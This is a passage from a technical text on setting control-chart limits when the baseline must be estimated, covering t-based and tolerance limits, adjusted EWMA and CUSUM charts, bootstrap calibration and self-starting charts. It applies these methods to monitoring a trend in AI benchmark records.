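Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior when the in-control variance level must be estimated*, shows that the results, taken at face value, can make it seem best to collect as little baseline data as possible. The example, from earlier work by Maravelakis and Castagliola, is a chart for detecting increases in variability, with an average in-control ARL of 370. With a known baseline, the chart takes 22.6 points on average to detect a 20% increase in the standard deviation. With 80 baseline samples it takes 20.5 points, and with only ten it takes 13.1.

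### Exact limits for one new point

For a straight-line baseline with normal noise, the $t$ distribution that gave the false-alarm rates of the eight-point chart also gives an exact correction of the average rate at any one new point. The alarm should sound when

$$|y_t - \hat y_t| > q\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{S_{xx}}},$$

where $q$ is the value that a $t$ variable with $m-2$ degrees of freedom exceeds, in either direction, with the intended probability.

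With eight baseline points and a rate of 0.27%, $q$ is 4.90 instead of 3. Multiplying it by the square roots found earlier, 1.27 at point 9 and 2.07 at point 16, puts the limits 6.2 and 10.1 estimated standard deviations from the line. Longer baselines need much smaller corrections:

| Baseline points | Limit at the first new point | Limit at the eighth new point | Limit when monitoring has lasted as long as the baseline |
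|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.2 s | 10.1 s | 10.1 s |
| 20 | 3.8 s | 4.3 s | 5.3 s |
| 50 | 3.3 s | 3.4 s | 3.9 s |

These limits make the false-alarm rate 0.27% at each point. Over the first eight new points, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most eight times that, or 2.2%. The actual chance is a little lower because all the tests share one baseline, so their false alarms tend to occur together.

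For the 13-record ECI line, $q$ is 3.85. In early November 2026, the limit would have been about 5.4 points above the line, compared with 3.6 for a plug-in chart. Claude Fable 5.2 was about six points above the line, so it would have crossed both limits, but it would not have crossed a limit based on Epoch AI's wider published interval.

### Tolerance intervals

The $t$-based limits form a prediction interval, which contains the next in-control point 99.73% of the time, averaged over baselines. The exceedance criterion requires a tolerance interval, which contains at least a stated share of all future values with a stated confidence. For a three-sigma Shewhart chart of single observations, the share is 99.73% and the confidence is $1-p$. As Does and colleagues note, users can therefore take their limits from the literature on tolerance intervals, which also covers non-normal distributions.

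In the eight-point example, a tolerance interval with 90% confidence reaches about 5.8 estimated standard deviations from the line at point 9 and 7.6 at point 16. Both limits are narrower than the $t$-based ones, whereas with 50 subgroups of five the exceedance criterion required the wider limits. With a very short baseline, a small share of samples have such a low noise estimate, or such a badly tilted line, that they dominate the average false-alarm rate. The bias criterion accounts for how high the false-alarm rate is in these samples, while the exceedance criterion only limits how many of them there are. Under the 90% tolerance limits, the average false-alarm rate would be 0.4% at point 9 and 1.1% at point 16, so both measures are worth checking when the baseline is very short.

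Some tolerance intervals assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. The simplest uses the lowest and highest baseline observations as its limits, and it needs about 1,440 baseline points to contain 99.73% of future values with 90% confidence. Later methods interpolate between the ordered observations or extrapolate beyond them, but Does and colleagues recommend the nonparametric approach only for large baselines. With eight or 13 points, the limits lie far outside the observed values, and their position depends on the assumption of normal noise.

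### Adjusted EWMA and CUSUM charts

Tolerance intervals don't give the right limits for an EWMA or a CUSUM, because successive values of the charted statistic depend on one another. Diko, Chakraborti and Does (2019), in *Guaranteed in-control performance of the EWMA chart for monitoring the mean*, solve the problem by searching for the limit numerically:

1. Choose the baseline size, the smoothing weight $\lambda$, the target ARL and the risk $p$, and start with the width $L$ that would be right for a known baseline.
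2. Draw random values of the two baseline errors, $Z$ and $Q$, from their known distributions.
3. Calculate the conditional ARL for those errors. To do this, divide the space between the limits into 201 narrow bands and work out the probability of moving from each band to every other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 5,000 times and sort the results.
5. If $p$ is 10%, look at the value that 10% of the results fall below. If it exceeds the target, stop. Otherwise increase $L$ slightly and go back to step 2.

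The search needs only the size of the baseline, not the data, so one table of constants serves every user. (The bootstrap, by contrast, works from each user's own estimates.) For subgroups of five, a target ARL of 200 and a 10% risk, some of the constants are:

| Baseline subgroups | $L$ for $\lambda = 0.1$ | $L$ for $\lambda = 0.2$ | $L$ for $\lambda = 1$ (Shewhart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.49 | 3.34 | 3.13 |
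| 50 | 3.16 | 3.12 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 2.86 | 2.92 | 2.96 |
| 1,000 | 2.53 | 2.70 | 2.85 |
| Known baseline | 2.45 | 2.64 | 2.81 |

With 30 subgroups, the limits have to be 42% wider for the EWMA with $\lambda = 0.1$ but only 12% wider for the Shewhart chart, which doesn't accumulate the error in the mean. For a target of 370, the search gave the same Shewhart constants as earlier analytical work, which is a check on the method.

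The next table shows how much the adjustment delays the detection of shifts when the baseline has 50 subgroups. Each entry is the median conditional ARL, and the shifts are in standard deviations of the subgroup means.

| Shift | EWMA ($\lambda = 0.1$), unadjusted | EWMA, adjusted | Shewhart, unadjusted | Shewhart, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (in control) | 133 | 696 | 178 | 369 |
| 0.25 | 66 | 198 | 149 | 285 |
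| 0.5 | 26 | 48 | 89 | 167 |
| 1 | 11 | 15 | 28 | 46 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 16 |

Diko and colleagues call the added detection delay negligible for shifts of one standard deviation or more. That is fair for the EWMA, but the adjustment makes the Shewhart chart take over 60% longer to detect a shift of that size. For a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, the adjusted EWMA's median delay is about as long as the interval between false alarms that the user originally asked for.

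Users can accept a weaker guarantee in return for faster detection. If the EWMA limits are set to guarantee an ARL of 130 instead of 200, again with 90% probability, about 20% of baselines give an ARL below 200, compared with 85% without any adjustment.

For the CUSUM, *An alternative design of the two-sided CUSUM chart for monitoring the mean* speeds up the search by replacing the bands with a generalized version of Siegmund's formula. The adjustment can be large. For the one-sided CUSUM used earlier, with ten baseline points and a known standard deviation, a limit of 2.84 gives an ARL of 100 if the estimated mean is exactly right. Guaranteeing an ARL of at least 100 for 90% of baselines requires a limit of about 6.5. With that higher limit, a chart whose estimated mean is exactly right has an in-control ARL of about 4,000 and takes 13 points on average to detect a shift of one standard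 deviation, compared with six at the original limit.

Does and colleagues compare all three charts after adjustment for the exceedance criterion. The CUSUM was fastest at detecting lasting shifts of almost every size, with the EWMA slightly behind. The Shewhart chart was about as fast only for very large shifts. The earlier ranking of unadjusted charts by false alarms is therefore a poor guide to choosing a chart once the limits are corrected. However, these results are for a level baseline, and the tables of constants don't allow for an error in the slope.

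### A limit on false alarms within a fixed period

Knoth objects that the exceedance criterion is hard to explain to users and makes the limits too wide. He proposes choosing a period and an acceptable chance of a false alarm within it, averaged over possible baselines. This applies the bias criterion to the chance of an early alarm. It avoids the distortion of averaging ARLs, because a baseline with an enormous ARL counts as one run without an alarm in that period, however long the run would have lasted.

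Knoth applied this to EWMA charts that monitor a variance. In the main example, the chance of a false alarm within 1,000 points is 25% and each sample contains five measurements. With 50 baseline samples and $\lambda = 0.1$, the upper limit rises by only 4.5%, from 1.645 to 1.720 times the baseline variance. As a rough rule, Knoth suggests widening the limits by 10% for 20 baseline samples, 5% for 50 and 3% for 100.

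Knoth reports that the adjustment has side effects. It sets the total chance of a false alarm by point 1,000 but does not control when the alarms come. The smaller the baseline, the more of them come very early, because users with bad baselines get their false alarms almost at once. The average in-control ARL also becomes nearly meaningless. For the chart above, it rises from about 3,500 with a known baseline to more than 800,000, and with $\lambda = 0.05$ it exceeds five billion.

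Detection slows most for small changes. With 50 baseline samples, the average delay in detecting a 20% increase in the standard deviation rises from 38 to 85 points, while for a 50% increase it rises only from 8.1 to 9.5. With fewer than 50 samples, a small change may go undetected for the entire 1,000 points.

A fixed period suits AI trends well because an observer can say how many new models they expect to chart before revising the baseline. To keep the chance of a false alarm over eight new points to at most 10%, the observer can set the $t$-based limits to allow a 1.25% chance at each point. With eight baseline points, this reduces $q$ from 4.90 to 3.52, and the limits become 4.5 estimated standard deviations at point 9 and 7.3 at point 16.

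### Limits that widen with time

Economists have tried to cap the chance of ever getting a false alarm. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, note that an ordinary test for a break, repeated with every new point, is certain to give a false alarm eventually. They propose boundaries that widen quickly enough to remove that certainty. Kojadinovic and Verdier (2020), in *Sequential change-point detection based on empirical d.f.s*, state the guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm approaches a chosen small value $\alpha$ as the baseline grows without limit.

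Horváth and colleagues extended the method to a family of boundaries for regression models in 2004. Horváth, Kokoszka and Steinebach (2007), in *On sequential detection of parameter changes in linear regression*, restate the rule. After $k$ new points, the analyst adds up their residuals from the baseline fit, which stays fixed, and raises an alarm when

$$\frac{1}{s}\left|\sum_{i=m+1}^{m+k}\hat e_i\right| \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt m\left(1+\frac{k}{m}\right)\left(\frac{k}{m+k}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

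The constant $c$ depends on $\alpha$ and on $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and ½ and controls the shape of the boundary. If $\gamma$ were ½, the right-hand side would be $c\sqrt{k+k^2/m}$. For a level baseline, the square root is the standard deviation of the summed residuals in units of $\sigma$, including the error in the estimated mean. The boundary therefore widens to allow for the same accumulated error that causes false alarms in a plug-in CUSUM.

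*Sequential testing with uniformly distributed size* (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2011) reproduces one of the 1996 boundaries, which multiplies this standard deviation by $\sqrt{a^2+\log(1+m/k)}$, where $a$ is 2.5 for $\alpha = 10\%$. With eight baseline points, this boundary allows the sum to reach $3.1\,s$ at the first new point and $10.5\,s$ at the eighth.

Protecting against false alarms over an unlimited period makes late changes hard to detect. Suppose the baseline has 300 points and the mean later shifts by one standard deviation. Ignoring noise, the sum crosses this boundary about 10 points after a shift at the start of monitoring, but about 76 points after a shift that comes 300 points later. A CUSUM avoids much of this delay because it returns to zero while the mean is unchanged.

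Anatolyev and Kosenok point out that boundaries of different shapes can have the same total false-alarm probability but spread the false alarms differently over time. They construct boundaries that spread them evenly, which is possible only if monitoring has a fixed end.

All these guarantees depend on a long baseline. In simulations with 300 and 600 baseline points, Horváth and colleagues found false-alarm rates between 5.9% and 8.4% where the design allowed 10%. But *Bootstrapping sequential tests for change-point analysis* (Kirch, 2009) notes that the large-sample theory is a poor approximation if the historical data set is rather small. The theory treats $s$ as the true standard deviation. With eight points and a level baseline, the error in $s$ raises the false-alarm chance of the first test alone to about 2.3%, from the 0.4% the theory implies.

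A sloping baseline is a greater problem. The theorem in the 2007 paper requires the explanatory variables to have roughly the same average during monitoring as in the baseline period, and a time trend can't meet that condition. In the eight-point example, error in the estimated slope raises the standard deviation of the sum of the first eight new residuals to about $10.7\,\sigma$, slightly more than the boundary of $10.5\,s$. Even if $s$ were exactly right, the sum would be outside the boundary at that point 32% of the time, more than three times the false-alarm probability allowed for all future points combined.

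### What a chart with wider limits can still detect

The $t$-based limits do control false alarms on a fitted line, so they show how large a change must be for a chart with a short baseline to detect it without excess false alarms. The table gives the size of change that the eight-point chart has a 50% or 90% chance of detecting. A jump raises the level by a fixed amount at point 9. A change of slope begins after point 8, so by point 16 it has built up over eight points.

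| Limits | Jump detected at point 9, even chance | Jump detected at point 9, 90% chance | Change of slope detected at point 16, even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known baseline, three-sigma | 3.0 σ | 4.3 σ | 0.38 σ per point |
| $t$-based, 0.27% per point | 5.9 σ | 8.8 σ | 1.2 σ per point |
| $t$-based, at most 10% over eight points | 4.2 σ | 6.6 σ | 0.87 σ per point |

With the stricter $t$-based limits, a jump has to be about twice as large to be detected as it would with a known baseline, and a change of slope about three times as large. Waiting doesn't help detect a jump, because the limits keep widening while the jump stays the same size. A jump of $5.9\,\sigma$ has an even chance of crossing the limit at point 9, but only about a 14% chance at point 16.

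A change of slope becomes easier to detect as the chart runs longer, but only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the old line also grows. Under the stricter limits, the chance of detecting a change smaller than about $0.72\,\sigma$ per point stays below 50% at each individual test.

A better test would help somewhat. If the analyst fitted all 16 points at once and tested for a bend at point 8, the test would have an even chance of detecting a change of about $0.8\,\sigma$ per point at the same 0.27% false-alarm rate. Most of the gain comes from using the new points to improve the noise estimate. But the analyst would have to know in advance where to look for the bend, and could run only one such test without raising the false-alarm rate.

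Suppose eight records had the pace and scatter of the current ECI line, which rises 14 points a year, with seven records a year and a standard deviation of 1.2 points. After eight more records, which would take more than a year, the strict chart would have an even chance of detecting an acceleration to about 24 points a year. Accepting a 10% chance of a false alarm over those eight records would lower the detectable pace to about 21, and with a perfectly known baseline it would be about 17.

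## How does bootstrap calibration choose a limit?

In the bootstrap, the analyst estimates the process from the available data and treats that estimate as the true process. The analyst then draws many artificial data sets from the estimate and repeats the original calculation on each. The spread of the results shows how far the original answer may be from the truth.

Gandy and Kvaløy use bootstrap calibration to meet the exceedance criterion, under which a stated share of users get at least the target ARL. Published tables of adjusted limits serve the same purpose, but they cover only standard charts with a level baseline and normal noise. The bootstrap also works for skewed noise and regression models, where no table exists.

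### The algorithm

Let $c(F;\hat\mu,\hat\sigma)$ be the CUSUM limit that gives exactly the target ARL when the chart uses the estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ and the new data come from the distribution $F$. The user needs the limit for the true $F$, which is unknown. An estimate of that limit is $c(\hat F;\hat\mu,\hat\sigma)$, where $\hat F$ is the distribution estimated from the baseline. With artificial data, the user knows the true distribution and can calculate both limits.

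1. Estimate $\hat\mu$, $\hat\sigma$ and $\hat F$ from the $m$ baseline points and calculate the limit that seems right.
2. Draw an artificial baseline of $m$ points from $\hat F$.
3. Estimate everything again from the artificial points, which gives $\hat\mu^*$, $\hat\sigma^*$ and $\hat F^*$.
4. Calculate the limit that would seem right to someone who had only the artificial baseline, and the limit that this person would really need. Record the difference between their logarithms:

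$$d^* = \log c(\hat F^*;\hat\mu^*,\hat\sigma^*) - \log c(\hat F;\hat\mu^*,\hat\sigma^*).$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. For a 90% guarantee, find the value $p^*$ that 10% of the differences fall below.
6. Set the limit at

$$h = c(\hat F;\hat\mu,\hat\sigma)\,e^{-p^*}.$$

The value $p^*$ is normally negative, because it comes from the artificial baselines whose apparent limits were furthest below what they needed. The last step therefore raises the limit. (The algorithm as printed takes the quantile from the other end, which would lower it. Gandy and Kvaløy's definition of the guarantee and their proof both require the lower one.)

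In pseudocode, with a target ARL of 100:

```
limit(G, mean, sd):
    return the h at which a CUSUM of (x - mean)/sd - k
    has an ARL of 100 when x comes from G

mean, sd = estimates from the m baseline points
F        = Normal(mean, sd)         # or the m points themselves
h_seems  = limit(F, mean, sd)

for i = 1 to B:
    x          = m random draws from F   # with replacement
    mean2, sd2 = estimates from x
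    F2         = Normal(mean2, sd2)      # or the points in x
    d[i]       = log(limit(F2, mean2, sd2))
                 - log(limit(F, mean2, sd2))

h = h_seems * exp(-(10% quantile of d))
```

Drawing from a fitted normal distribution makes this a parametric bootstrap. Drawing from the observed points themselves makes it nonparametric.

The earlier CUSUM example, with ten baseline points and a known standard deviation, is simple enough to work through by hand. If an artificial mean is wrong by $Z^*$ standard errors, Siegmund's approximation gives the limit needed for that error.

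| Error in the artificial mean, $Z^*$ | Share of artificial means at or below this | Limit that seems right | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 2.84 | 15.8 |
| −1.28 | 10% | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| −1 | 16% | 2.84 | 5.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| +1 | 84% | 2.84 | 1.9 |

The 10% quantile falls in the second row, so $p^*$ is about −0.82 and the adjusted limit is $2.84 \times e^{0.82}$, or about 6.5. The earlier search for a limit with a 90% guarantee gave the same value because errors in the artificial means have exactly the same distribution as errors in real ones. Gandy and Kvaløy show that the parametric bootstrap is also exact when the standard deviation is estimated, provided the noise is normal, the allowance is a fixed number of estimated standard deviations, and the number of draws is very large.

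### Why the logarithm helps

In other cases the correction is approximate. It assumes that the gap between the two limits behaves the same way in the artificial data as in reality, but the gap tends to be wider when the limits are higher. In their simulations, Gandy and Kvaløy fix the allowance in the units of the data, so the limit that seems right depends on the estimated noise. A correction of a fixed number of units can then be too small for one baseline and too large for another. Taking logarithms of the limits turns the gap into a ratio, which varies less, and prevents the adjusted limit from falling below zero.

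### Simulations with 50 and 500 baseline points

Gandy and Kvaløy simulated 1,000 normal baselines of each size and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from each. Without the bootstrap adjustment, only about half of the charts reached the target ARL of 100. With 50 baseline points, more than 20% had an ARL below 50. With the adjustment, about 90% reached the target, as intended.

The next table shows how often the adjusted limit was high enough. The design value is 90%, and each figure has a simulation error of about one percentage point.

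| What the bootstrap adjusts | Parametric, 50 points | Parametric, 500 points | Nonparametric, 50 points | Nonparametric, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for an ARL of 100 | 88.1% | 89.2% | 84.6% | 89.3% |
| Log of that limit | 89.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Limit for a 5% chance of a false alarm within 100 points | 87.8% | 89.0% | 84.3% | 89.1% |
| Log of that limit | 89.7% | 89.3% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

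With 50 points, the logarithm adds one or two percentage points. It matters much more to a user who keeps a fixed limit and wants a lower bound for the chart's ARL. Without the logarithm, the parametric bootstrap's bound for 50 points held in all the simulations, so it was far too cautious. Using the logarithm reduced that share to 92.8%.

Such a bound can be useful by itself. *spcadjust* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2017) describes a software package for the method and applies it to a three-sigma Shewhart chart with 250 baseline points. The nominal ARL is 370, but the bound guarantees with 90% confidence only that the ARL is at least 213.

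Gandy and Kvaløy report that detection takes only slightly longer with the adjusted limits. For the CUSUM with $k = 0.5$, 50 baseline points and a target of 100, the adjusted limit is about 4.2 instead of 2.84, by a rough calculation. If the baseline estimates are right, the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from six points to about nine. Three more points take three hours in a factory that measures hourly, but about five months at seven new AI records a year.

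Because a plug-in CUSUM needs so much baseline data, Saleh and colleagues (2016) used the bootstrap to design a chart whose ARL exceeds the target with a specified probability, whatever the size of the baseline. They also found that this design has a relatively small effect on detection. Their work assumes normal data and a level baseline, and Diko and colleagues later published tables for that case.

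Does and colleagues prefer those tables where they apply. The bootstrap gives a slightly different limit each time it runs, so they suggest averaging the limits from about 100 runs. Using more draws within a run also reduces this variation, and *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 draws for routine use. Neither method makes up for a short baseline, because both reduce only the randomness of the calculation.

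### When the noise is not normal

*Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits*, an earlier paper by Chatterjee and Qiu (2009), used the bootstrap to set CUSUM limits for data with an unknown distribution. The method was designed to match the nominal ARL, but it gave no guarantee for the individual user. Gandy and Kvaløy's nonparametric version also handles data with an unknown distribution, and it adds such a guarantee.

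They tested it on data from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed to the right, and from a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which is less skewed. In both cases the parametric bootstrap, which still assumed normal noise, failed to give the intended guarantee. The nonparametric bootstrap did well, especially with 500 points.

A longer baseline doesn't correct the parametric bootstrap, because its error comes from assuming the wrong noise distribution rather than from estimating the mean and standard deviation. With exponential noise and a perfectly known mean and standard deviation, the CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 2.84$ has an ARL of about 45 instead of 100, and it would need a limit of about 4.0 to reach 100. As the baseline grows, the estimates become less uncertain, and the parametric bootstrap's limit moves back towards 2.84.

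For Shewhart charts, though, Gandy and Kvaløy mainly recommend the parametric bootstrap, because a small sample contains few or no values far out in the tail. The limit then depends on the assumption that the data are normal, and violations of it can be hard to notice. In *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2017) simulated a chart of single observations with 1,000 baseline points and noise from a $t$ distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which looks almost exactly normal. When they calculated the ARL as if the noise were normal, about a third of the charts missed the target, compared with the intended 10%. Simulating the ARL from the observed noise reduced the share to 10%.

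### Charts based on a regression

The method carries over to a chart of residuals. If $y_t$ is the outcome, $x_t$ the list of explanatory variables and $\hat\beta$ their estimated coefficients, the CUSUM is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + y_t - x_t\hat\beta - \Delta/2\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift that the user wants to detect. Gandy and Kvaløy resample whole observations, so each outcome keeps its own explanatory variables. They then refit the regression to each artificial baseline and compare limits as before.

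Their test used three explanatory variables (one binary, one uniform and one normal), with normal noise and a target ARL of 100. The results were very similar to those for a level baseline, although the guarantee held slightly less often. In an example from the software paper, with 500 past observations, the adjustment raises the limit from 2.75 to 3.14. Gandy and Kvaløy also tried the method on a chart of survival times designed to have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. About 60% of the charts met that requirement without an adjustment, compared with about 90% with one.

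As in the studies of linear profiles, the explanatory variables don't drift away from their baseline values, so the results are a poor guide to a trend over time.

### Keeping the dates fixed

Resampling whole observations suits a trend badly because it also resamples the dates. Hesterberg explains the alternative, which is to keep the explanatory variables as they are and resample only the residuals. Gandy and Kvaløy suggest this for variables that are not random, but they don't test it. Because the ARL of a trend chart can be infinite, the target here is the chance of a false alarm over the next $n$ points, with assumed release dates. The algorithm becomes:

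1. Fit the line $\hat a + \hat b\,t$ to the baseline and calculate the residuals.
2. Create an artificial baseline at the original dates by adding a randomly chosen residual to the line at each date.
3. Fit a new line to the artificial scores and estimate the noise again.
4. Simulate many sets of $n$ future scores around the original line, chart their distances from the new line, and find the limit that keeps the chance of a false alarm low enough. This is the limit needed.
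5. Repeat step 4 with future scores simulated around the new line, using the noise estimated from the artificial baseline. This gives the limit that seems right.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, then adjust the original limit as before.

If the analyst simulated scores only for the baseline period, the adjustment would be much too small, because the slope error grows afterwards.

### Six baseline points

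Six points allow $6^6 = 46{,}656$ ordered resamples, but only 462 if order doesn't matter. On average, a resample contains about four different points. About 2% of resamples contain no more than two different points. One in 7,776 repeats a single point six times, which makes the estimated standard deviation zero and leaves the chart undefined.

If the analyst resamples the six ECI records before the 2024 break as whole records, about 9% of the artificial baselines contain only models from the 14 weeks between December 2021 and March 2022. A line through those four records rises by about 45 points a year, compared with 9 for all six. A third of the resamples leave out Claude 3 Opus, the record that lowers the slope.

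Keeping the dates fixed avoids these slopes, but there is still too little information about the noise. The residuals of a fitted line understate the noise by a factor that Hesterberg gives as $\sqrt{(m-p)/m}$, where $m$ is the number of points and $p$ is the number of fitted coefficients. For a line fitted to six points, the factor is 0.82, so the artificial noise is 18% too small. For 13 points, it is 8% too small.

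Multiplying the residuals by $\sqrt{m/(m-2)}$ corrects their average size, but the simulation can still draw only those $m$ rescaled values. The largest of the six rescaled ECI residuals is only 1.5 estimated standard deviations from the line, so no simulated future score could be three standard deviations from the line used to generate it. The simulation would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a false alarm on a Shewhart chart. The problem is smaller for a CUSUM, because several moderate residuals can add up to a large sum.

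Short baselines also make bootstrap intervals too narrow. Hesterberg calculates that a simple bootstrap interval for a mean, designed to miss on a given side 2.5% of the time, does so 4.8% of the time with ten normal observations and 7.7% with five. The same calculation for a slope fitted to six points gives about 9%. For the smallest samples, Hesterberg suggests that assuming a smooth or parametric distribution may be better than resampling the data.

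A parametric version for the six ECI records would draw the noise from a normal distribution with the estimated standard deviation of 5.2 points. Suppose the observer wants the chance of a false alarm over the next 11 records to be at most 10% for 90% of baselines. By a rough calculation, the CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ would need a limit of about 22. The actual CUSUM reached only 5.1. Even if the old line were exactly right, the 11 new scores would have to average about 13 points above it to cross that limit. They averaged 3.6 points above it.

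This limit allows for errors in the level, the slope and the size of the noise, but it depends on the noise being normally distributed. The parametric bootstrap avoids the degenerate resamples, which the observer can see, by relying on an assumption that six points are too few to check well.

### Dependent points

Ordinary resampling also destroys the order of the points. If neighbouring points are positively correlated, the artificial baselines look more informative than the real one, and the adjusted limit is too low. There is little research on this combination of problems, according to Does and colleagues, who cite Weiß and colleagues as one example.

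Block resampling keeps short runs of consecutive points together, so each artificial series preserves the dependence within a run. The method needs many runs to choose from, but six points contain only four runs of three, and 13 points contain only 11, most of which overlap.

Weiß and colleagues instead assume a model in which each deviation from the mean equals $\rho$ times the previous deviation plus independent noise. The analyst estimates $\rho$, calculates the noise terms that the model implies, resamples them, and builds each artificial series one point at a time. The rest follows Gandy and Kvaløy's algorithm. For charts of single observations with a target ARL of 370, the table shows the share that miss the target. This share should be 10%. Both methods use nonparametric resampling.

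| Correlation between neighbours | Baseline points | Independent resampling | Model-based resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 15.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 35.1% | 16.0% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 14.9% | 11.5% |

The charts in these simulations test each point separately. Ignoring the correlation would probably do more harm to a CUSUM.

*An AR-sieve bootstrap control chart for autocorrelated process data* resamples the noise of an autoregressive model in a similar way and reports that the method works even for small samples. A baseline as short as the ECI's is still difficult, because the estimate of $\rho$ is too low on average. For equally spaced points around a fitted line, the bias is approximately $-(2+4\rho)/m$, by a standard result. With 13 points, a true correlation of 0.25 would give an average estimate of about 0.02, which matches the estimate around the current ECI line. Resampling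 with that estimate would treat the records as almost independent.

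## Can a chart learn its baseline while it monitors?

Wider limits and bootstrap calibration both keep the baseline fixed once monitoring starts. A self-starting chart re-estimates the baseline with every new point and rescales each deviation to account for the estimation error. It needs only a few points to begin, and its false-alarm rate is exactly as designed if the data are independent and normally distributed. After a real change, however, the new data gradually become part of the baseline.

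### Hawkins's self-starting CUSUM

D. M. Hawkins proposed the method in 1987 for a level baseline whose mean and standard deviation are both unknown. Let $\bar x_{n-1}$ and $s_{n-1}$ be the mean and standard deviation of the first $n-1$ points. The next point, $x_n$, has variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean of the earlier points has variance $\sigma^2/(n-1)$. While the process is in control, the gap between them therefore has variance $\sigma^2 n/(n-1)$, so the ratio

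$$T_n = \frac{x_n - \bar x_{n-1}}{s_{n-1}}\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

follows Student's $t$ distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The last step converts it to a standard normal value:

$$U_n = \Phi^{-1}\big(F_{n-2}(T_n)\big).$$

$F_{n-2}$ gives the probability that a $t$ variable falls below $T_n$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the standard normal value with the same probability below it. The conversion shrinks large deviations when the noise estimate is poor. A ratio of 3 becomes 1.9 after four earlier points, 2.3 after eight and 2.9 after fifty.

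The charted values are also independent of one another, even though they all use the same early data. Adding a constant to every observation, or multiplying every observation by a positive number, leaves every $U$ unchanged. For normal data, Basu's theorem implies that any quantity with this property is independent of the sample mean and standard deviation. The next charted value depends on past observations only through that mean and standard deviation, so it is independent of all the earlier charted values.

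A CUSUM of these values therefore has the same in-control run lengths as one with a known baseline, and it can use the same limit. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 2.84$, the ARL is about 100, however short the warm-up (the initial points collected before charting begins). A plug-in chart with ten baseline points and a known standard deviation needed a limit of about 6.5 to guarantee that ARL to 90% of users. The self-starting chart guarantees it only on average over all possible warm-ups.

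### Extending the method to a trend

For a sloping baseline, the analyst fits a line to the earlier points, predicts the next one and divides the error by the same square root as in the $t$-based limits:

$$w_n = \frac{y_n - \hat y_n}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1}{n-1} + \dfrac{(t_n-\bar t)^2}{S_{xx}}}}.$$

Here $\bar t$ and $S_{xx}$ come from the first $n-1$ points. Brown, Durbin and Evans called the values $w_n$ recursive residuals in their 1975 work on the stability of regression relationships. Dufour (1982) describes them as standardised one-step-ahead prediction errors, which have mean zero, equal variances and no correlation if the coefficients are stable. If the noise is normal, they are also independent. Dividing $w_n$ by $s_{n-1}$, the noise estimate from the earlier fit, gives a $t$ variable with $n-3$ degrees of freedom, which the analyst converts to a normal value as before.

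The arithmetic is manageable by hand if the points are one time unit apart. With $m$ earlier points, the square root is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{(m+1)(m+2)}{m(m-1)}}.$$

The sum of squared residuals also has a simple update, because each new point adds $w_n^2$ to it.

In an invented example, the four warm-up scores are 100, 103, 104 and 107. The fitted line has a slope of 2.2 and predicts 109.0 for point 5. Its squared residuals add up to 0.80, so with two degrees of freedom the noise estimate is $\sqrt{0.80/2} = 0.63$. The fifth score is 110, one point above the prediction. Dividing that difference by the square root, 1.58, gives $w_5 = 0.63$, and dividing $w_5$ by the noise estimate gives 1.00. A $t$ variable with two degrees of freedom is below 1.00 with probability 0.789, and a standard normal variable is below 0.80 with the same probability.

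The analyst then adds the fifth score to the baseline. The slope rises to 2.4, the prediction for point 6 is 112.0, and the sum of squared residuals becomes $0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20$. The table continues in the same way, with a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$.

| Point | Score | Prediction | Error | $w_n$ | $t$ ratio | Degrees of freedom | $U_n$ | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 109.0 | +1.0 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
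| 6 | 111 | 112.0 | −1.0 | −0.69 | −1.09 | 3 | −0.92 | 0 |
| 7 | 116 | 113.7 | +2.3 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 4 | 1.86 | 1.36 |
| 8 | 119 | 117.3 | +1.7 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 5 | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| 9 | 122 | 120.6 | +1.4 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 6 | 0.97 | 2.55 |

The last three scores climb from 2.6 to 4.2 points above the original line, but the charted values fall from 1.86 to 0.97. The line has tilted upwards to follow the new scores, and the noise estimate has risen from 0.65 to 1.01 because the chart counts part of the change as noise. A plug-in CUSUM based on the first four scores would have passed 2.84 at point 7, but an alarm based on only four baseline points means very little.

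### The dispute over the first readings

In 2015, Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer asked whether self-starting charts remove the estimation problem. They held the first readings fixed and calculated the conditional ARL. It varied significantly between sets of first readings, though surprisingly little compared with a chart that uses a standard Phase I estimate.

The variation is smaller because new data dilute the early errors. Suppose the warm-up has ten points and its mean is one standard error too low. The first charted value is then too high by about 0.3 standard deviations. On a plug-in chart that error is permanent, but on a self-starting chart it has halved by the eleventh new point.

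Lombard and Hawkins reply that Keefe and colleagues measured a different procedure. Hawkins's method requires the user to collect fresh warm-up data after every alarm. Each warm-up then produces a single run length, and the average over many runs equals the design ARL. A conditional ARL describes a user who reuses the same warm-up data after each alarm, in which case the charted values are no longer independent standard normal variables.

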